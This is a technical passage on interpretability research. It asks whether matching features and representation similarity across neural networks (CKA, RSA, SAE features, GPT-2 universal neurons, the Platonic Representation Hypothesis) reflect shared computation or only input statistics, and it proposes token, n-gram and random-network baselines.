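The choice of measure matters for images too. Moving a detailed photograph a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, but a convolutional network responds to both versions in much the same way. Two such networks will both represent the versions similarly because of their common design, and pixel similarity does not predict this well.

The toy example can show what an imperfect measure costs. Suppose there are many more pairs of inputs, with the shared and private parts in the same proportions. The measured input similarity correlates at r with the true shared part, and its errors are unrelated to either network. The corrected correlation is then

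$$\frac{0.8\,(1-r^2)}{1-0.8\,r^2}$$

It is still 0.43 with r = 0.9 and 0.67 with r = 0.7, so even a fairly good measure of input similarity leaves much of the inherited agreement in place.

Cui and colleagues' regression has no constant term, which is a further problem for RSA. The omission is harmless for CKA, because the entries of a centred RSM sum to zero, but RSA uses distances, which are never negative. Suppose three pairs of inputs are 2, 3 and 4 apart, and both networks turn a distance x into 2 + x/2, which gives 3, 3.5 and 4. The best-fitting multiple of x is 1.12x, which leaves remainders of 0.76, 0.14 and −0.48 in both networks. These remainders agree perfectly, although each network's distances are a straight-line function of the input's. Adding a constant to the regression would remove this agreement.

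The correction can also remove too much. In the table of four pairs, suppose pairs 1 and 2 each join two images of the same animal, while pairs 3 and 4 join images of different animals. Both networks might have learned to recognise the animals, and so computed the part (2, 2, −2, −2) themselves. If images of the same animal also have similar pixels, the regression still subtracts this part, because it removes everything proportional to the input similarity, whether a network inherited it or computed it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that researchers want to keep the input's similarity structure in some neuroscience applications.

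### Simple features carry most of the weight

Two networks may keep the same simple property of the input and discard most of the rest. Their CKA and RSA scores can then be high because of that property, even if the networks also compute something more difficult.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to output an easy feature, the value of a single entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. By the end of training, it got both right on every test example, so both mattered equally for its output.

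Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the network's last hidden layer each feature could predict, and the easy feature predicted far more than the hard one. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

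The easy feature needs almost no computation, since a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues report that this imbalance in variance affects RSA. They found similar biases in image and language tasks, though architecture, optimiser and task could shift or even reverse them.

For CKA, the size of the effect follows from the formula. Suppose each of two networks represents one easy and one hard feature in perpendicular directions. All the features are independent and equally often on and off. If the easy feature has a share s of the variance, and the networks have the same easy feature but different hard ones, then

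$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

| Easy feature's share of variance | CKA if only the easy feature matches | CKA if only the hard feature matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

CKA squares the shares of variance, so a moderate imbalance between them becomes an extreme imbalance in the score. Two networks can score 0.94 when they have only the value of one input entry in common, and two networks that perform the same difficult computation can score 0.06.

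Subtracting the input similarity hardly changes this. In a list of 32 independent entries, the easy feature makes up only 1/32 of the input's variance, but in the 80% case it dominates the variance of the network's activations. The network's RSM is then only weakly related to the input's RSM as a whole, so the regression subtracts almost nothing and the score stays at 0.94. Language models could have the same problem with the current token. A model's activation may depend strongly on this one token in a long input, and a K⁰ that weights all the tokens equally would capture little of the resulting agreement.

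### Low scores for equivalent networks

A dominant simple feature can hide agreement between networks as well as exaggerate it. For example, two networks that share only the difficult computation score 0.06. In *Contravariance Theory*, a mathematical paper on comparing networks with brains, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that even networks with identical outputs can score below 1.

Their example starts with a layer that has two features. A second network has ten copies of the first feature, and its next layer gives each copy a tenth of the original weight. The two networks compute exactly the same function, but the first feature now counts ten times as much in the second network's RSM. With M copies, and two independent features of equal variance, the CKA between the networks is

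$$\frac{M+1}{\sqrt{2\,(M^2+1)}}$$

This gives 0.77 for ten copies and approaches 0.71 as M grows. Rescaling a feature, or adding features whose effects cancel in the next layer, can also change the score without changing the function. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that even perfect agreement up to a linear map does not guarantee an RSA near 1, and they report similar results for linear CKA.

They propose two repairs. The simpler one reduces each network to its essential features, drops the duplicates and gives every remaining feature the same weight:

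$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf{f}_j\mathbf{f}_j^{\top}}{\|\mathbf{f}_j\|^2}$$

Here **f**_j lists the activations of feature j over all inputs, and m is the number of essential features. The other fix is to weight each feature by how strongly the next layer uses it, relative to the size of the feature's activations or incoming weights.

Equal weighting gives the network with ten copies the same matrix as the original, so the two score 1. It would also reduce the dominance of easy features. In the table above, two networks that share only the easy feature would score 0.50, whatever that feature's share of the variance. But a feature that fires on one token would count as much as a feature for a complex concept. A network with thousands of these single-token features would still score highly against any other network with the same tokenizer.

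Finding the essential features is also difficult in practice. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply to minimal networks, which have no redundant units. The researchers leave open whether trained networks and brains are close enough to minimal. They argue that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal networks that solve a sufficiently hard task. Their main result is that if two such networks agree up to a linear map at a late layer, their individual features also match in the layers before it, except in rare cases.

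If trained networks meet these conditions, that would be a reason to expect universality that doesn't depend on inherited similarity, but it wouldn't show how much of a measured score comes from the input. Yamins and Nayebi themselves note that untrained networks with successful architectures often predict brain activity well above chance, though typically less well than trained ones.

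## Building an input-only baseline

A language model computes every activation from the text it has read, so a predictor with the whole text and unlimited computing power could account for all the agreement between two models. An input-only baseline is therefore informative only if its predictors use only part of the text or limited computation.

To make this exact, let G be the set of predictors that the researcher allows. For a feature with activation a(x) on the text x, the baseline is the member of G with the smallest average squared error:

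$$\hat g_a=\arg\min_{g\in G}\,E\big[(a(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

The remainder is a(x) − ĝ_a(x). If G contains every function of the current token, ĝ_a is the feature's average for that token, and the correlation between two features' remainders is the within-token correlation. G can also contain functions that read the whole text but are limited in what they compute, such as weighted sums of word counts.

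Agreement is trivial only relative to a particular set of baseline predictors, G. Adding predictors to G can only reduce the variance of a remainder, but it can raise or lower the correlation between two remainders. For instance, if two features split the occurrences of one token between them, their correlation goes from near 0 to −1 once the baseline includes the token. A remaining correlation of 0.3 under one baseline therefore doesn't limit the correlation that a richer baseline would leave. Researchers should name G before they see any matches, because a sceptic could otherwise keep enlarging it until nothing remained.

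The features a baseline should include depend on the claim. Someone who claims that two models detect sarcasm needs a baseline that includes simple cues to sarcasm, such as exclamation marks and the word "obviously". Position in the text probably matters less.

### What each baseline accounts for

| Baseline | Agreement it accounts for | Agreement it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | Single-token features; learned groups of tokens, such as weekdays | Anything that depends on context |
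| Token plus position | Also features that fire at the start of a text | Effects of the preceding words |
| n-grams with back-off | Also fixed phrases, such as "COVID-19" | Topic; links over longer distances |
| Bag of words (weighted counts of the words so far) | Topic and style, such as mathematical prose | Word order |
| SAE trained on the embeddings | Features that an SAE finds in the vocabulary alone | Anything that depends on context |
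| Random weights and random embeddings | Input structure that survives without training | Anything learned, even that "cat" and "Cat" are related |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Also word similarities stored in the embeddings | Statistics that the layers learn |
| Random labels | Effects of training on the inputs without meaningful categories | Anything that depends on the real labels |
| Shallow trained model | Statistics that one layer can learn, such as bigrams | Mechanisms that need several layers, such as induction heads |

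The first four baselines predict individual activations, so a researcher can subtract their predictions. A randomized network doesn't predict the activations of a trained network's features, so the researcher repeats the whole analysis on two random networks and compares the results. This gives less information about any single match. Suppose 30% of features match between two random networks and 50% between two trained ones. The 20-point difference does not measure the share of features that reflect shared computation, because training may have replaced many of the token features with others.

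Some measures are also meaningless for a random network. One common SAE score measures how much of a language model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Heap and colleagues point out that a randomized model predicts badly with either.

A network with random weights and trained embeddings can also contain learned computation, depending on how the embeddings were trained. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhong and Andreas in which transformers learned surprising algorithmic abilities although training adjusted only the embeddings and left the other weights random. Embeddings trained this way make use of the random layers. Heap and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the embeddings from ordinary trained models.

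Training on random labels suits image classifiers, where it left the first layer's energy profile almost unchanged. Language models have no close equivalent because their labels are the next tokens of the text, and randomizing those would also destroy the word statistics that the baseline is supposed to include.

A shallow trained model can be too strong a baseline. Even one transformer layer combines information from different positions, so subtracting everything it can predict may remove some of the computation that the universality hypothesis is about.

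### The test step by step

For a baseline that predicts activations, the test has six steps:

1. Choose the description of the input and the rule for matching features.
2. Split the text by document into an estimation part and a test part.
3. On the estimation part, compute each feature's mean activation for every value of the description, such as every token.
4. On the test part, subtract these means from the activations.
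5. Correlate the remainders of all pairs of features and find each feature's best match again.
6. For each layer, report the raw correlation, the remaining correlation and the share of each feature's variance that remains.

Splitting by document matters because a document repeats its own names and phrases. If an article about Starkville is divided between the two parts, the estimates for "Starkville" will fit the test part unusually well.

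The fifth step requires a new search, not just a check of the original pairs, because the subtraction can change a feature's best match. For example, a feature may correlate most strongly with a single-token feature before the subtraction and with a context-dependent one afterwards.

But taking the best of many candidates inflates the result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) analyse this effect for layers in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If a researcher compares M pairs of unrelated layers and reports the highest score, that score is expected to exceed the average by an amount at most proportional to √(log M). The same problem affects features. GPT-2 Small's dictionary for one layer has 24,576 features. Among that many unrelated features, the best correlation over n independent positions is roughly √(2 ln(24,576) / n), or about 0.14 for 1,000 positions and 0.045 for 10,000.

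That estimate assumes well-behaved activations, but sparse features can correlate much more strongly by chance. Two features that each fire only once in the test text, on the same word, have a correlation of 1. Requiring a minimum number of firings helps, as does choosing the matches on one half of the test text and measuring their correlation on the other.

The share of variance is necessary because a correlation can be computed even when almost no variance remains. At the embedding layer, a lookup by token and position leaves none, so the remaining correlation is zero divided by zero. In practice, rounding errors would produce arbitrary numbers. The correct entry for that layer is "no variance remains", not a correlation of 0.

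### A token with 5% frequency

Suppose a test text has 4,000 tokens, of which 200 are the word "the". Features A and B come from two models and fire only on this word, each on half of its occurrences. B fires on 75% of the occurrences where A does:

| Occurrences of "the" | B fires | B does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| A fires | 75 | 25 |
| A does not fire | 25 | 75 |

Each feature is on at 100 of the 4,000 positions, and both are on together at 75. Their covariance is 0.01875 − 0.025² = 0.018125, and each has a variance of 0.024375, so their raw correlation is 0.74.

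Each feature's average on "the" is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves a remainder of +0.5 or −0.5 at each occurrence of the word. The product of the two features' remainders is +0.25 at the 150 positions where A and B agree and −0.25 at the 50 where they differ, so the products sum to 25. Each feature's squared remainders sum to 50. The within-token correlation is 25/50 = 0.5, and about two thirds of the original covariance came from the token.

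The remaining correlation of 0.5 may still be trivial. Suppose half the occurrences of "the" follow a preposition, and each feature independently fires on about 85% of these and 15% of the others. Both features would then fire together on about 75 occurrences, as in the table. A baseline that includes the previous word would reduce the remaining correlation to about 0.

Shuffling gives the same answer as subtraction here and needs no estimated averages. Gröger and colleagues compare two models' activations after randomly reordering the inputs for one of them, repeat this many times, and take a high percentile τ of the resulting scores as the new zero. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

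$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Their shuffle pairs each input with another arbitrary input, so it also breaks up the pairs in which both models read the same token. Two random embedding tables would therefore still score well above τ, and the calibration doesn't remove agreement that comes from shared input. It was designed to correct for chance similarity in wide and deep networks, which is a different problem.

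The researcher can adapt it by shuffling only among occurrences of the same token, so that every shuffled pair still shares its token. Gröger and colleagues mention this kind of restricted shuffle for grouped data. In the example, A and B would correlate at about 0.49 after such a shuffle. With a large sample, τ would be close to that value, and the calibrated score would be (0.74 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.5, the same as the within-token correlation.

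### Phrases that occur only once

The description of the input has to be longer to account for phrases, but most longer token sequences are rare. If a seven-token sequence occurs only once in the text, its average activation is the activation at that one place, so subtracting the average leaves exactly zero. The baseline then appears to explain everything, even if the activations are random noise.

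Suppose a feature's activations on a phrase vary independently with variance σ², and the researcher estimates their average from n occurrences. After subtracting this estimate, the remainder has variance (1 − 1/n)σ² on the text used for the estimate. On new text, the variance is (1 + 1/n)σ², because the error of the estimate adds to the natural variation.

| Occurrences of the phrase | Remaining variance, same text | Remaining variance, new text |
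|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2σ² |
| 2 | 0.5σ² | 1.5σ² |
| 10 | 0.9σ² | 1.1σ² |
| 100 | 0.99σ² | 1.01σ² |

The correct value is σ² in every row. Using separate test text removes the false appearance of a perfect explanation but gives rare phrases too much weight. The covariance between two features grows by the same factor, because the errors in both averages come from the same few occurrences. A phrase that occurred once in the estimation text therefore counts twice as much as it should in the overall result.

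Back-off reduces this error. For a phrase z with n occurrences and average ā_z, the researcher mixes the average with the estimate m for the shorter phrase z′, which leaves out the earliest token:

$$m_z=\frac{n\,\bar a_z+\kappa\,m_{z'}}{n+\kappa}$$

If the shorter phrase has an estimate of 0.2, the longer phrase occurred once with an activation of 1, and κ is 4, the estimate for the longer phrase is (1 + 0.8)/5 = 0.36. With 100 occurrences and the same average activation, it would be 0.97.

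When a phrase is missing from the estimation text, the baseline can only use the estimate for a shorter phrase. Any agreement that depends on the full phrase then stays in the remainder, where it can be mistaken for deeper computation. Researchers should therefore report what share of test positions the longer phrases cover. They can also add two artificial features that depend only on the last three tokens. If the remaining correlation between these features is well above zero, the trigram baseline is too weak to support any conclusion about real features.

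To find the phrases that most activate a feature, Ma and colleagues averaged the feature's activation over every occurrence of each phrase. They excluded rare phrases by keeping only bigrams that appeared at least three times and trigrams that appeared at least twice. An average of two values is very noisy, but they used the averages only to choose phrases to insert into other texts, where a poor choice would have no effect.

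### Designed contrasts

A researcher can also write the test passages, so that the token is the same by construction and needs no estimate. Two kinds of contrast are useful:

| Change between two passages | Feature for the word | Feature for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, different meaning ("river bank", "savings bank") | no change | changes |
| Different word, same meaning ("doctor", "physician") | changes | no change |

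To compare two models, the researcher records how much each feature's activation changes between the two passages and correlates these changes between the models over many pairs of passages. For the word "bank", a token lookup always predicts zero change, so any correlation must come from the context.

The context can also be simple, since a bigram table can distinguish "river bank" from "savings bank". A stricter test compares "The dog that chased the cat into the garden was black" with "The cat that chased the dog into the garden was black". At "black", both sentences have the same current word, position, last five words and word counts, but a different animal is black. A feature that distinguishes them must use the order of words further back. This still doesn't show that the feature tracks grammar, because a sum that gives earlier words less weight could also separate the sentences.

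Paraphrases test whether a feature follows the meaning when the words change. Ma and colleagues included this requirement in their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. In their tests, a paraphrase of a reasoning passage counted against the feature if the feature's activation fell below 5% of its highest value on the original examples. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if activation exceeded 50% of that value. The procedure ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it had found three such passages of each kind.

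Ma and colleagues tailored the passages to each feature's weaknesses, which is sensible for testing a label. Adapting this method to compare two models requires giving both the same passages, written before anyone looks at their features. Otherwise the passages will expose the weaknesses of one model's feature and reveal little about the other's.

Contrasts also cover only the distinctions that somebody thought to test. They work best as a second test for features that a correlation has already matched, while subtraction can screen every feature in a dictionary.

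### Precedents from probing

Researchers faced the same difficulty earlier with probes for grammatical properties such as part of speech. Many words are nearly always nouns, so a probe that recognises such a word can label it correctly even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

Zhang and Bowman tested this in 2018 by training classifiers to predict grammatical categories from the activations of a recurrent network (an older design that reads text word by word) with random weights. The classifiers did strikingly well, but their advantage disappeared when they had less training data. This is likely because the random network preserved the identity of the words, and the classifiers needed many examples to learn a category for each one. Random-weights baselines for SAEs use the same idea, and SAEs also train on a lot of data.

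Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They gave every word a fixed random label, so a classifier could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. It measures how much of the result memorising cannot explain. If a classifier gets 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 7 points. Li and Subramani's random labels for word forms were a control of this kind.

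An equivalent for feature matching would be an artificial feature that fires on a random half of one token's occurrences. It represents nothing beyond the token. If the token makes up 5% of the text and the other model has an ordinary single-token feature for it, the two features correlate at just under 0.70. A study that accepts matches above 0.7 would only narrowly reject this pair.

### The dispute over subtraction

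Some researchers would object to subtracting the structure of the data at all. If networks are meant to represent that structure, removing it removes the convergence these researchers want to explain. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version of this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

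Their mathematical argument describes an idealised world that consists of a sequence of events. Images and text each record every event through a one-to-one function. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from randomly chosen pairs. For suitable data, its best solution f satisfies

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+c$$

where PMI is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, based on how often they occur close together, and c is a constant. A one-to-one recording preserves all the probabilities, so the PMI of two events is the same in images and in text. Both networks should arrive at the same similarities between events.

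Word2vec also extracts PMI from a table of word counts. So the two sides can agree on what produces this convergence and still disagree about its significance. Those who would subtract it say it reveals little about computation, because a table of counts can reproduce it. Huh and colleagues say their hypothesis predicts agreement on such statistics.

Modular addition shows that the statistics can fail to reflect the computation. Because each input number is independent of the answer, every pair of values occurs with probability 1/n², the product of the separate probabilities, and every PMI is log 1 = 0. The PMI table therefore contains no information about addition. It couldn't explain why two networks add in the same way, and two networks with identical tables could add differently. Huh and colleagues call PMI only one candidate for the shared representation, so this limitation applies to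 that candidate and leaves the broader hypothesis open.

The claim that models agree on more than the form of a shared input is also testable. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that stronger models trained on the same data may become more alike just because they are better at capturing its quirks. Convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence, and convergence between an image model and a language model is better still. Comparing an image model with a language model also serves as a baseline, because the two have no pixels or tokens in common.

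Huh and colleagues tested it with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models, then measured how often the two agree on which items are close together. For n items, if N_k(i) and N′_k(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

Better language models tended to agree more with the image models. With 1,024 pictures and k = 10, the expected score for unrelated models is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

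In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured newer models in the same way. On the Wikipedia data, the best pair of layers from an image model and a language model scored 0.143, an average of about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten. Two image models reached 0.538, and two language models about 0.5. With detailed, human-written captions, image-text agreement rose above 0.3. The agreement on Wikipedia was strongest in later layers, which is hard to explain by raw input structure alone.

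However, the gap between 0.143 and about 0.5 can't be read as the trivial part, because two image models share both pixels and information about the scene that a short caption leaves out. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), richer captions increase the agreement, but the gains stop well before it reaches the level of two models that read the same kind of data. The agreement comes close to that level for broad categories but falls short on the finer order within a category.

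Agreement on broad categories may need little computation on the language side. Captions of dog pictures tend to contain the word "dog", so simple word counts would put many of them close together. A direct test would replace the language model with a bag of words and measure how many neighbours the image model then shares with it. If word counts also scored 0.143, the result would be evidence about the image model and the captions, but not about shared computation in the two networks. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, raises the related objection in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

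### Which convergence survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffle to 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, and that little evidence remains for convergence in their overall geometry. The correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence of a trend.

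*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all pairs and depends on their numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links two models share. This agreement remained after calibration and generally increased with capability.

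They then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how well the models agree on its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D-\log D'|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here D and D′ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and τ sets the tolerance. Both agreement and its rise with capability shrank as τ decreased. But lowering τ quickly makes the requirement severe. If two distances differ by 10%, the link has a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01, a setting that You and colleagues describe as moderate. So the weaker result at that setting is not very surprising.

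Both papers use shuffles that break the link between pictures and their captions. This rules out chance as an explanation for the agreement, but it doesn't rule out agreement that arises because the caption contains the word "dog" and the picture shows a dog. This test can therefore show which form of convergence is real, but not whether it is trivial.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found a strong positive correlation between a word's frequency and how similarly different language models represent it. They attribute this to noise in the representations of rare words, for which data is scarce. That fits the view that models converge by learning the statistics of their data, since models can estimate those statistics better for frequent words. But two tables of counts would show the same correlation, so it doesn't favour that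 view over trivial convergence.

Results on capability are more informative about computation. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models on the detailed captions. The models' agreement with an image model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and at 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions, but it did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Huh and colleagues had earlier found a relationship with GSM8K only among the more aligned models, so the GSM8K result may depend on the models and captions used.

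If the newer result holds, a language model's similarity to an image model tracks how much it knows about the world better than how well it calculates. Convergence on the world's statistics is relevant evidence about whether a feature is real, and subtracting it would discard that evidence. But the raw score is a poor guide for transferring an arithmetic circuit from one model to another, and the correlation that remains after subtraction is the number to use for that purpose.

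## What published universality results show once the input is accounted for

Most studies that match features across language models report raw correlations next to a baseline for chance. One extra number per feature would limit how much of those correlations the input can explain. Let R²_a be the share of feature a's variance that an input-only baseline, such as a token lookup, explains. The part of the correlation between features a and b that comes from the token is then at most

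$$\sqrt{R^2_a\,R^2_b}$$

If the token explains 30% of each feature's variance, it can account for at most 0.30 of their correlation. To account for all of a correlation of 0.72, it would have to explain about 72% of each feature's variance. Researchers can measure this share (R²) in each model separately, without matching features.

### Two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on each of two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each of the 4,096 features in a dictionary from the first model to the feature in the second model whose activations correlated with it most. The median best correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for the models' neurons.

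SAE features match better than neurons do, but the comparison doesn't show why. SAEs tend to isolate single-token features, which would raise the median even if the models shared no deeper computation. Each feature's match was also chosen from 4,096 candidates, compared with only 512 for each neuron. Bricken and colleagues did not run the same matching on two models with shuffled weights. The median of 0.72 could therefore reflect shared computation, input structure or simple statistics.

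For four features, they did report something close to an input-only baseline. They wrote a simple rule for recognising each kind of text, such as whether a token belongs to Arabic script, and correlated the rule with the feature. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, assuming that the second model's feature correlates with the rule as strongly as the first model's does.

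| Feature | Correlation between models | Correlation with the rule | Part the rule explains | Correlation after removing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Base64 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

Most of the agreement remains after accounting for the rules, but the rules are crude. The Arabic rule covers both bytes of a split character, while the feature typically fires only on the second. The base64 rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. If the second model's features differ from the rules in the same ways, that alone would produce some of the remaining correlation. A lookup table for the last two or three tokens would capture these differences, and using it as the baseline would show whether the input explains the rest of the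 agreement. Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to analyse, so the figures may not be typical.

They also found features resembling those that other researchers had reported in different models. These included neurons for base64, hexadecimal strings and text in capitals in models with another activation function, and a German detector in another SAE. Agreement across different designs is harder to achieve than agreement between two seeds. But a reader could recognise all of these categories from the characters alone, so a simple function of the input could detect them too.

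### Agreement in downstream effect

In a one-layer model, each feature has a nearly fixed effect on the logit of each possible next token, called its logit weight for that token. The two Arabic features' activations correlated at 0.91, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23.

The gap was even larger for two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their logit weights correlated negatively. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next. Their weights differ on the rest of the vocabulary, but those weights are small and probably mostly noise, since the models already give those tokens low probability after "pone".

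To give less weight to this noise, Bricken and colleagues looked only at the token that actually comes next. If feature i has activation f_i at position j and logit weight v_i for the next token, its attribution there is

$$s_i(j)=f_i(t_j)\,v_i(t_{j+1})$$

The attribution similarity of two features is the correlation of these values over many positions. It closely matched activation similarity, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy for both kinds of universality in their models.

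This is good evidence that input structure alone is not the explanation. Two untrained models may both have a feature for "file", but their weights for the tokens that follow "file" would be unrelated. If many different tokens follow, the correlation between the models' attributions would be near zero. The exception is a feature like the one for "pone", which is almost always followed by the same token. Its attribution is then its activation times a constant, so the correlation between two untrained models would be perfectly positive if their constants have the same sign and perfectly negative if not.

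Two features can have similar effects on their models' predictions because both models learned the same simple statistics. A bigram table also predicts a full stop after "pone", and any two models that learn this bigram will have a high attribution similarity. Attribution adds no information about context beyond what activations give. Once the current and next tokens are fixed, both features' logit weights are constants, so the attributions correlate as the activations do, apart from the sign. To rule out simple statistics, researchers would need to compare the features only where an n-gram table predicts the next token badly. If the features still helped their models in the same places, a short phrase could not easily explain the similarity.

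### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They computed correlations over 100 million tokens and subtracted a baseline. The excess correlation of neuron i is

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

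where M is the set of the other four models, ρ is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in one of its layers. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

The random mixtures, which approximately rotate the layer, test whether individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the layer. They don't remove agreement that comes from the input. Suppose a single-token neuron has a counterpart with a correlation of 0.9, in a layer of 4,096 otherwise unrelated neurons of equal variance. A random mixture contains only a little of the counterpart, so its typical correlation with the neuron is 0.9/√4,096, or about 0.014. The best of 4,096 such mixtures would reach about 0.06.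 The neuron's excess correlation is therefore about 0.84, so it counts as universal.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families and illustrated four kinds. Letter neurons fire on a particular letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Another neuron fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Position neurons depend on the distance from the start of the text, and a medical neuron fires in texts such as research abstracts. The current token, the previous token or the position defines each of the first three kinds, and word counts could probably identify the fourth. These are only examples of families, so they don't show what fraction of the 1,253 neurons are trivial. One could measure that fraction by subtracting what a lookup by the last two tokens and position predicts for each neuron, then searching for matches again.

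The universal neurons also have large weights and are inactive on most tokens, but sometimes fire very strongly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that each neuron responds to one specific thing, and a letter neuron would also fit this description.

Analyzing the neurons' weights gives better evidence of shared computation. Some late neurons lower the probability of a whole set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. A few raise or lower the model's overall uncertainty about the next token. Others control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which in effect turns the head on or off. Shared input doesn't force models to develop neurons that turn attention heads off. The neurons that suppress years are less clear evidence, because similar tokens have similar unembedding vectors for statistical reasons.

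A later study with a similar title, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the models' loss, which shows that the models use them, but a model would also use neurons that only encode the current token. Universal neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output, and the study suggests that they encode critical low-level information. The growth in deeper layers is harder to attribute to the current token, because the token is usually harder to read from those layers, but phrases and topics in the input could still explain it.

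### A transformer and a model without attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention. At every token, each Mamba layer uses a small convolution to mix the token with the few before it, then updates a running state that it carries through the text. Both models use the same tokenizer and training data.

They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, which gave 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba dictionaries for the feature whose activations correlated most with it over a million tokens. They repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

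| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random SAE | below 0.20 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia with another seed | 0.725 |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

Training a new SAE lowers the average from 1 to 0.806, using a new seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that architecture makes little difference to most features.

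The random SAE has as many features as the Mamba SAE, with the same number active at once. It controls for the advantage of picking the best of many sparse candidates, but it hasn't learned to isolate tokens. The other two comparisons use the same tokenizer and text as the main one, so single-token features can match in all three. None of the baselines removes the effects of input structure or simple statistics. Training an SAE on a randomized Mamba would help control for input structure, and measuring within-token and within-phrase correlations would help control for simple statistics.

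Over 25% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The 2024 preprint *Towards Universality*, by Wang, Ge and colleagues, describes the features with correlations near 1 as typically very simple, firing only on individual tokens. If these features make up exactly a quarter of the dictionary and match at 0.98 in both Mamba and the second Pythia model, the averages for the remaining features would be about 0.58 and 0.64, respectively. Both are still far above the random baseline, but some of the remaining features surely depend on the token or on short phrases too. In one example from the published paper, features for the phrase "more or less" matched at 0.83.

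The preprint also tested the link between complexity and matching more systematically. GPT-4o read each feature's ten strongest examples and rated its complexity from 1 to 5. Simpler features had higher correlations, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models. Most of the complex features with a match had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features for the same abstract theme may respond more strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation.

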